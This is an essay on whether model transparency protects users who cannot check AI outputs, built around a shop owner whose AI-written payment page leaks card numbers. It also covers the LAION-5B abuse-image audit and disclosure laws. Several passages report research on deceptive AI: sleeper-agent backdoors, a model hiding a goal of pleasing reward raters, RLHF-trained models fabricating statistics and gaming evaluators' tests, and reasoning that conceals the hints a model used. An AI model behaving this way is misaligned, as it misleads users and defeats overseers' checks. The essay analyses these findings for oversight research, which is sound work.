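# How far model transparency supports oversight by users who cannot check AI outputs

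## What can be inspected in an AI model, and why many users cannot check its answers

Transparency in artificial intelligence means letting people inspect some part of an AI model: the numbers that determine its behaviour, the text it learned from, the computations it performs while answering, or the documents its developer writes about it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, call it the most widely cited principle in AI ethics. However, many people now use AI models for work they lack the skill to judge, and it is not obvious what they gain from transparency.

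A shop owner who cannot read code might ask an AI model to write a payment page for her website, put the page online and test it by buying something from herself. The money reaches her account, but she does not see that the page also copies every customer's card number into a plain text file on the web server, where anyone who guesses the file's address can open it.

### What there is to inspect

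The model she used is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model turns input into output. A small model such as Meta's Llama-2-7B has about seven billion of them. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run, retrain or measure the model. But a printout would show only decimals, and no programmer could find the leaking payment page by reading them.

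Training data is the text and other material, such as web pages, books and code, from which the model learned its weights. A single page is readable, but there is too much to read in full, so an inspector has to search by program and needs some idea of what to search for, such as old tutorials whose code stores card numbers unprotected. Developers seldom allow even these searches. Smith and colleagues describe training data as particularly opaque.

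A model's internals are what happens inside it while it produces an answer, mainly its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. Activations change with every question, while the model's weights stay fixed. Both look like long lists of decimals. Interpretability methods translate weights or activations into statements people can understand, but for now this is specialist work.

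Two further materials are in plain language, the model's written reasoning and its documentation. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the shop owner could read it, but it is more text from the same model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models often did not reveal that they had used hints supplied with the question. Documentation, such as the "model cards" that developers publish, describes the model's general performance and limits but cannot cover her particular page. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information often lacking and uneven.

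An inspector's options depend on their access. The shop owner has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internals. A developer can therefore disclose something to one group and nothing to another, so the word "transparency" alone does not specify who can see what. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. They found that 53% of the builders said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28% of the end-users. Because the survey measured satisfaction, it does not show whether the other 72% of end-users would be safer if they could inspect more.

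Unlike all of these, verification means establishing whether a given output is correct, however the model produced it. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, which are decisive inside a specified system (a proof assistant, a type checker), from empirical checks, which give probable answers through observation, and institutional checks, such as appeal and review. They count software tests as empirical because tests are incomplete. The shop owner's trial purchase was a very limited empirical check. A security specialist who tried to break into the page would have run a better one without knowing anything about the model.

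### Why an answer goes unchecked

She skipped the better check because she lacks the skill. Lack of skill is one of three reasons people leave outputs unchecked, and the remedies differ.

She lacks the skill but could hire a programmer for an afternoon, so her problem is partly the cost and partly that she doesn't know she needs one.

Other users have the skill to check answers but lack the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recalls the lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases that a language model had generated, although any lawyer can look up a case. It also gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. Both are examples of overreliance, which means following a model's answer when it is wrong.

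Some questions have no agreed standard for a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments. Unsolved scientific problems raise a similar difficulty because nobody yet knows the right answer. Hiring an expert does not settle either kind of question. If inspecting the model can ever do something that checking the answer cannot, it is most likely to do so for these questions, since there may be no way to check the answer.

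### A good whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists described the shop owner's difficulty long before language models existed. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repair as its main example. The customer knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists "the provision of software programs" among the prime examples, along with medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city.

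A driver can tell when a mechanic has done too little because the car still does not run. The shop owner also received too little work, but has no such warning because the payment page runs perfectly.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the idea to language models, which he treats as experts whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. His experiments use a simple market. Half the customers have a big problem and half a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes small problems; an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A fix is worth 10 to the customer, and staying away is worth 1.6. Theory predicts that experts who care only about profit, and who bear no liability, will always deliver the cheap treatment, and that competition will push the price down to 3. A customer who works all this out should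 still buy, because the expected gain is

0.5 × (10 − 3) + 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 2,

which beats 1.6. Everyone with a big problem pays for a treatment that does nothing, and nobody in the market has miscalculated. So continued demand for a service is poor evidence that it serves the people who cannot judge it. (Human experts often behave better than this, as Erlei notes, because many are more honest than the theory assumes.)

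Dulleck and colleagues tested one way of letting customers see more in an experiment with 936 participants. In some conditions, customers could see which treatment they had received, but not whether it was the one they needed. In others, the seller was liable and had to solve the problem. Liability was crucial to how well the market worked, while visibility had at most a minor effect. Giving the shop owner the source code of her page puts her in roughly the same position as the customers who could see their treatment, because she can see what she received but not whether it is what she needed.

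Disclosure worked in one of Erlei's experiments. Human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as self-interest or the efficiency of the whole exchange. These markets outperformed markets with only human experts when consumers could see the chosen objective, but not when it was hidden. However, consumers saw a short label that they understood, and the design of the experiment guaranteed that it was true. A file of model weights is neither short nor understandable to consumers, and outside the laboratory someone has to confirm that what a company discloses is true.

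### Three origins of the same leak

Suppose a customer's card is stolen and a programmer finally finds the text file. The leak could have come about in quite different ways.

The error may be a single mistake. In that case, the model usually protects card numbers but failed to this time, and the page might have been fine if the owner had asked again. General knowledge about the model helps little here beyond giving a rough estimate of the risk, so somebody has to check this particular page.

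The flaw may be systematic, meaning that the model learned an outdated practice from its training data and repeats it for every shop that asks. A researcher could discover this by searching the data, if the developer allows it, or by requesting a few hundred payment pages and testing them, which requires only black-box access. The shop owner benefits even if she never hears of the research, as long as the developer fixes the model before she uses it.

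A model may also have a hidden behaviour, a harmful tendency that it does not show in ordinary use or admit when asked. Researchers have deliberately built such models, including a "sleeper agent" that writes flawed programs only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. A user could run a few hundred tests and find no flaws if none of the prompts contained the trigger. The promise of white-box access is clearest in cases like this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained an open model to hide its objective of pleasing the automated raters used in training. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover that objective, but specialists could see a related feature activate inside the model.

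Inspection may therefore help with one of these and be useless against another. People arguing about whether transparency protects users often go wrong by not specifying which one they mean.

### Can skilled people catch wrong answers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether careful readers can usually spot wrong answers, using people with more skill than the shop owner. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to finish training a model. People rate outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. The developer then trains the main model to score well with the reward model. A model trained this way may learn to give answers that people approve of, whether or not they are right.

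The experiment compared models before and after such training on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers and many teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The training reward for programming depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators rely on a few simple tests of their own. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments.

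| Task and training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while their correctness barely changed. After training, the reading model invented statistics, quoted selectively, and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The shop owner's trial purchase is this kind of simple test.

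Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs with a probe, a small detector that reads a model's activations. An earlier probe had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly (a score of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%) in a sleeper agent, a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. A similar probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model, whose errors nobody had planted.

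Later work has weakened the paper's central claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that the model could not have determined the right answer in about 86 to 88% of the reading examples. The reward model was not given the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this in one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, the result reversed, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. The original team replied that limited information is part of a realistic set-up, since human raters do not read everything either. The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, and they do not dispute that training on human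 feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The criticism concerns what RLHF did to the models, so it does not apply to the "before" figures. Before any RLHF, skilled and paid evaluators already accepted between 30 and 47% of the wrong outputs in the table. On the reading task they misjudged more than 40% of cases, when random guessing would have misjudged half. They had the skill to check the outputs but not enough time. Wen and colleagues did not test less capable evaluators, who would probably not have done better.

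Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who discussed a question with a model moved towards its guess, though less strongly when the guess was wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more frequent in a simulated marketplace. This result supports the worry about training on approval without relying on Wen's set-up, but the study measured misleading language, not whether anyone believed it.

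The shop owner cannot judge the page, and even a programmer in a hurry might approve it. People disagree about what would protect her. Some hold that publishing a model's weights and training data protects even people who never look at them, because others can look on their behalf. Konrad and colleagues, among others, argue that inspecting a model cannot replace checking what it produces in a particular use. Others agree that such checks are needed but maintain that interpretability and external audits still add protection, especially where nobody can judge the answer.

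## The case for opening weights and training data to the public

Supporters of open models expect outside specialists to examine a model on behalf of users who cannot check it themselves. Once a developer publishes the model's weights and training data, specialists anywhere can study them without asking permission. When one of them finds a fault, the developer can fix it for every user.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing weights lets outside researchers look for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with what the model does. Regulators, civil society and businesses that build on the model can examine it too. Testers can also attack the model with the tools a criminal would use, which is more realistic than sending questions to a company's server. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise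 concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company with a stake in the argument because it has released open models.

Open weights also have a benefit that does not depend on outsiders examining the model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, points out that people can run an open model on their own machines and keep their data from third parties. This may protect the privacy of a shop owner who uses a model to build her payment page, but it does not make the page any safer.

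### From disclosure to a protected user

Suppose the leak is systematic, a pattern the model learned from old tutorials. Openness helps the shop owner only if five things happen.

1. The developer discloses the training data, or at least the weights.
2. Someone with the skill to recognise the fault inspects what the developer disclosed.
3. The inspection produces a finding, for instance that the tutorials are in the data and the model copies them.
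4. The developer corrects the model, or somebody warns the people who use it.
5. The correction or warning reaches the shop owner before a thief finds the file.

If any step fails, she gets nothing. Even if each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Supporters can reply that inspection gets many attempts. This is the "many eyes" argument, which the programmer Eric Raymond popularised in the 1990s to explain why open-source software works. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, summarise it as the principle that, given enough independent reviewers, all bugs are shallow, meaning that somebody will find them easy to spot. If each of *n* reviewers has a probability *q* of spotting a fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

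1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each reviewer has a 1% chance (*q*) of finding the fault, 300 reviewers would find it about 95% of the time. But they have to actually look, and in different ways, since 300 people who run the same test count as one. If *q* is zero, adding reviewers doesn't help.

Popular open-source software can meet these conditions. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and anyone can easily turn the published code into a program and confirm that it matches the one they are running. Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison between open-source software and language models fails, because people cannot read weights and very few organisations could repeat the training. Supporters of openness can accept much of this and still point out that only people the developer employs or invites can review a closed model.

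### The risk of discovery as a deterrent

Openness might protect users even if nobody inspects the weights or data, because a developer who knows that outsiders could discover misconduct has a reason to avoid it. Zingg and colleagues report a modest version of this argument, that even a slightly higher risk of detection could discourage malicious behaviour.

A small increase in the chance of discovery can deter cheating when the penalty is large. Suppose a company could save $1 million by training on data it has no right to use, but would lose $50 million if someone found out. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the company still gains by cheating. At 3%, it is $1.5 million, which is more than the company would save.

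Deterrence works mainly on conduct that the developer chooses. It can stop a company from planting a back door or concealing a defect it knows about. It has less effect on a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed, and the shop owner's leak may well have come from such a flaw. Still, a company that expects scrutiny may test more carefully before release. Zingg and colleagues warn that openness gives people a false sense of security if the deterrent is weaker than they assume.

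A developer can also reduce the risk of discovery by disclosing less. Text and images collected from the web often include copyrighted or personal material. Anyone can search a published dataset for such material, but it is harder to prove that a closed model was trained on it. According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty of this kind has already led to a decline in open training data. So if disclosure is voluntary, developers who fear discovery may withhold their data instead of avoiding misconduct. This seems to me the best argument for requiring some disclosure.

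### How outsiders found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, which the non-profit LAION compiled and published for research. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

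LAION's disclosure was unusually complete. Besides the links and captions, it had published automated estimates of how likely each image was to be explicit, along with numerical descriptions of what the images showed. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used both the estimates and the descriptions in his search.

Inspection was harder, and having many people look at the data had not been enough. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel, who said that his team began work around September, after an outside party had reported suspicious content and could not get anyone to act. Until then the evidence was anecdotal, partly because the law forbids people to search for such images.

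Thiel's team could search for abuse images without viewing them by using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches the image at a given address and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The service accepts about five queries a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. The sample from the original tip produced no matches. The team then tried the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit, and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them and could remove false matches. Next, the team searched the dataset for images with similar content and checked those. The child-safety organisation Thorn supplied software that could flag images not yet in any database, and a US clearing house provided another list of fingerprints.

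PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reported that the search found more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside experts verified about 1,000. The verified images make up fewer than one in five million of the dataset's links. Someone browsing the dataset might have come across an example, but could not have measured the extent of the problem.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. The organisation was best placed to correct the dataset, but LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months.

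The repair took eight months. One difficulty, Thiel told Hendrix, was that anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries in the same revision to make the few illegal ones hard to pick out. It compared the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. During the clean-up, Human Rights Watch reported another 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

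The new version keeps people who train models on it from collecting the known images. It did not change the image generators that developers had already trained on the old version, where Thiel thought most of the harm lay. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed the model days after a researcher asked why it was still available, and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models. Removing a model from one website does not delete the copies people have downloaded, and NTIA notes that a developer cannot take back released weights.

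Outside oversight therefore worked for the dataset, but only partly helped the people whom the trained models could harm. Thiel said he could do the analysis only because LAION was open about its data. He expected some readers to blame openness for the problem, but suspected that closed image generators had it too, to varying degrees. He also said that LAION could have filtered out every known image while compiling the dataset, had it consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION did not do this check, but its openness allowed somebody else to do it later.

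The case was also easier than the shop owner's because child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known abuse images, which a computer can use to recognise a match. There is no such fingerprint for an outdated coding habit spread over thousands of tutorials.

### What the law makes developers disclose

LAION published its data voluntarily. Developers of language models differ in how much they release. Zingg and colleagues list closed models such as GPT-5, models with only their weights open, such as Llama 4, and fully open models such as OLMo. The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information, but what they must disclose depends on who receives it.

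The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the provider to give organisations that use such a system instructions covering its accuracy, its limitations and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by overriding its output. Neither requirement applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A chatbot that writes code for a small shop is not on the high-risk list, so these articles would not help the shop's owner even once they apply.

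Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which include the kind she used, and has applied to newly released ones since August 2025. Regulators can request technical documentation, and companies that build on a model receive information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, explains that authors who have refused to let developers train on their work cannot independently inspect the data, so the summary is their only routine source of information. He argues that the duty suits regulatory oversight better than the needs of people who would act on the information.

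California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians must post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve listed topics. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has challenged the law on constitutional grounds, including freedom of speech. IAPP's *xAI v Bonta a constitutional clash for training data transparency* reports that the trial court declined to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI has appealed.

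The law's defenders say the summary helps users directly, without relying on outside experts. California's attorney general told the appeals court that it will help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It says, for example, that parents care whether the chatbot on a child's phone was trained on datasets known to contain child pornography.

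However, a parent who saw LAION-5B named in a summary would know about the problem only because Thiel had already searched the dataset itself. A summary can help people apply someone else's finding, but Thiel could not have made his from a summary. The shop owner would benefit even less, because if she read that her model learned from public code, she still would not know whether her page leaks.

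None of these provisions opens a model's weights, internals or full training data to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology counts this in California's favour, stressing that AB 2013 does not require developers to hand over datasets, proprietary algorithms or source code. This limit makes the law easier to defend in court, but it gives outside inspectors little to examine.

### What openness needs in order to work

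Some of the strongest supporters of open models accept that publication is not enough. In *Position* (2026), Tan, Vincent and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, call open weights "inert" on their own because only a small elite has the money, computing power and engineering skill to use them. Volunteers cannot reliably provide the sustained work that safety testing and monitoring require. They also argue that outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims without access to the training data and later training methods. They propose publicly funded institutions to host and maintain open models, so that people without these resources can benefit too.

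Although open weights help outsiders find faults, they also make it harder for the developer to get repairs to every user. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for all its users at once, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. If the shop owner's website tool runs on last year's copy, it will still have the leak after the original developer has repaired the model.

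Smith and colleagues note that disclosure can support accountability only if an audience can engage critically with it. For LAION-5B, that audience was a research team with access to PhotoDNA and partners who could legally confirm its findings. The team started work about five months after the first warnings appeared in the forums.

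## The case that inspection cannot stand in for checking results

The shop owner needs to know whether her payment page leaks card numbers. Critics of relying on transparency say that even a complete view of the model would not tell her, because she would learn about the model rather than the page. One of their arguments is about what kind of explanation helps a person make a single decision when she has an AI answer in front of her. Another is about institutions, and starts from the fact that societies let surgeons operate without knowing what goes on in their brains.

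### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. The paper tries to make sense of earlier studies, in which explanations sometimes improved decisions, often made no difference and sometimes led people to follow wrong advice more often. Its standard of success is "complementary performance", where a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

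The main example is a maze. A model predicts whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it outputs only "yes", a person can either accept the answer unchecked or solve the maze herself, in which case the model has saved her no work. If the model also highlights a path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer if the path is good and works on the maze herself only if it isn't.

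A model asked whether a maze has a way through could list the features that influenced its answer, such as the number of dead ends or the width of the corridors. Even if that list described the model's workings perfectly, the user still wouldn't know whether the answer was right.

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a hard problem easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But to check a proposed colouring, one only has to look at each link once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of links. (The comparison is a little loose, since a computer solves ordinary mazes quickly. For a person with a pencil, though, following a path is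 much easier than finding one.)

With a reliable check, even a bad model can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the model's correct answers and rely on herself for the rest. If she does equally well on the images that the model gets wrong, her accuracy becomes

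0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

By the same calculation, a person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55% with the check. Without it, neither person has a reason to consult a model that is wrong 90% of the time.

Whether an explanation lets a user check an answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. A model asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. A model asked whether a film review is positive might answer "positive" and highlight the praise for the special effects. That praise may well have produced the answer, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and the user has to read the whole review to find that out.

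An explanation is "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the user check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. Conversely, a list of a large model's weights is faithful but useless for checking an answer. The shop owner would gain more from a security scanner that reported in plain English where the card numbers were going, even though the scanner has no access to the model.

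Faithful explanations can sometimes expose an error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps in practice. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or right for a bad one, in which case a person who rejects the reason discards a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld support their theory with a tally of earlier experiments.

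### What the person checking has to know

The maze check works only when the model's answer is that there is a way through. If the answer is that there is none, the model has no path to show, and a highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that every other path does too.

It is likewise easier to prove to the shop owner that the payment page leaks than that it is safe. If it leaks, a tester can give her the address of the text file, and she can open it in her browser and see her customers' card numbers without reading any code. Nobody can show her comparable proof that the page is safe, because that claim covers every way in which a page might leak, so she has to rely on the tester's thoroughness.

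Comparisons are harder to check than simple yes-or-no questions. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the model has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit shows that someone can reach it, but not that the others are further away. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, although the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. Someone who asks a model for the best loan or treatment faces the same difficulty.

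The person also needs some knowledge of the subject. Anyone can check a path through a maze because everyone knows that it may not cross a wall. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. One requirement is that people who could not have solved the problem know enough to recognise the solution. The shop owner doesn't know enough about program code to meet this requirement. Even if somebody highlighted the line that saves the card numbers, she might not see what was wrong with it.

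A user who cannot check an answer can still judge whether she or the model is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld call her reliance "strategy-graded" when she follows the model because she expects it to do better than she would. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time. They argue that following the model is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

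By this standard the shop owner was right to trust the model over herself, since she cannot write a payment page at all. But she could also have hired a programmer. To compare the programmer with the model, she would have to judge the source of the page instead of the page itself, and for that she would need to know how often each produces a page that leaks data.

### How a novice can choose between experts

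Philosophers have long discussed how to judge a source without sharing its expertise. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when she has no opinion of her own to measure them against. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

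- the arguments that the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- what third parties think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can use all of these without knowing how an expert's mind works, which is why they matter to the case against inspection. But most are weaker than they look, and some are weaker still when the expert is a language model.

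A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, so she has to rely on how well he argues, for instance whether he can answer every objection. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can appear better informed than they are. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not its original answer was right.

Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose the shop owner asks model X whether her page is safe, and then asks model Y. Let H be the claim that the page is safe. Goldman shows with probability theory that the weight of their combined testimony is

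When X and Y both say H, the strength of their combined evidence for H is the product of two ratios:

[P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H and H) / P(Y says H | X says H and not H)]

The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to say H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X says H.

The left-hand ratio measures how much more likely X is to approve a safe page than a leaking one. The right-hand ratio measures what Y adds. If X approves 90% of safe pages and 30% of leaking ones, its approval has a weight of 3. If Y makes its own judgment with the same accuracy, the combined weight is 9. But if Y is just as likely to agree with X when the page leaks as when it is safe, the right-hand ratio is 1 and the total stays at 3. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Two models that learned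 from the same outdated tutorials may be close to this case, and the shop owner cannot tell whether they are.

Credentials have a related weakness, since Goldman treats them as a form of agreement by the experts who award them. An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that information without understanding oncology, and it is a good reason to be cautious about a developer's claims for its own model.

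Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. She can score some answers that she couldn't judge when they were given, because they become easy to check later. In the year 2000, only astronomers could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses can therefore earn the trust of people who know no astronomy.

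A track record is less useful for the payment page, because it includes only the failures that somebody noticed and traced to their source. A customer whose card is stolen learns about the theft, but probably not that it began on the shop's website, so the model that wrote the page could keep a good record.

O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency destroys secrecy but often does nothing to reduce deception, which is what damages trust. She adds that transparency can even increase deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public may choose evasive words. To place trust well, people need to trace a claim to its source and run some checks on it.

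Scholars of government make a similar distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) applies this distinction to the AI systems that public authorities use. A published file of weights is only nominally transparent to the shop owner.

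O'Neill's alternative, which she calls intelligent accountability, is that professionals should give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. The novice then needs to trust only that competent people are checking, and institutions are needed to arrange those checks.

### Licensing the surgeon

Konrad and colleagues build their case on institutions of this kind. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that an understanding of a model's internals should decide whether anyone may use it. They regard such understanding as useful evidence, but argue that it is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently. They also argue that it is insufficient, because an organisation can use a model that everyone understands for something that nobody monitors or is accountable for.

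Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgeons. Before a surgeon may operate alone, she must pass examinations and practise under supervision. Afterwards, others monitor her results, patients can sue her, and the authorities can withdraw her licence. Examiners may ask her how a disease works, but nobody asks for a theory of how her brain reaches a decision. Konrad and colleagues say that demanding such a theory for AI applies a different standard from the usual one, not just a stricter version of it.

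They also argue that authorities should approve particular uses instead of whole models, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' speed and quality on many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex managerial task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Similarly, a model that writes excellent product descriptions for the shop may write dangerous payment pages.

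This unevenness also weakens the comparison with surgeons. An examination covers only a sample of what a surgeon will do, and it works because people who are good at the sampled tasks are usually good at similar ones. Examiners can infer less from a sample of a model's work. Approving models only for narrow uses reduces the problem, but it requires many examinations.

### Six conditions, applied to the payment page

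Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for letting an organisation use a model in a sensitive area. For each condition *i*, a score *v*ᵢ is 1 if the arrangement is in place and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it isn't. The lowest score decides the result:

VC_min = min *v*ᵢ

VC stands for "verification coverage". A single zero on a required condition is enough to withhold permission.

The table shows how the conditions apply to the shop owner, who asked a general chatbot for her page, and to an imaginary website company that uses the same model to build payment pages for small shops. The company scans every page for security holes before it goes online but never checks it again. The scores are illustrative.

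| Condition | What it asks | Shop owner | Website company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-scoped authorisation | Has someone approved the model for this particular use? | 0 | 1 |
| Independent checkability | Does something other than the model check the output? | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice failures after launch? | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | Is a named person or organisation responsible? | 1 | 1 |
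| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 0 | 1 |
| Revocation | Are there fixed triggers for withdrawing the model? | 0 | 1 |

The company's average is 5/6, or about 0.83, but its VC_min is 0. The minimum rule makes sense here because the missing condition undermines another one. The company has promised to suspend the service after a certain number of leaks, but it doesn't monitor the pages, so it may never learn of any. Konrad and colleagues allow evaluators to publish a weighted average if they also show all six scores.

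The shop owner's column shows a problem with assigning responsibility. Konrad and colleagues place the duty to verify on whoever puts a model to consequential use. This is sensible if the website company builds the page, because the company can hire a security specialist. But if the shop owner copies the code from a chatbot, the duty seems to fall on her, even though she is the person the system was supposed to protect.

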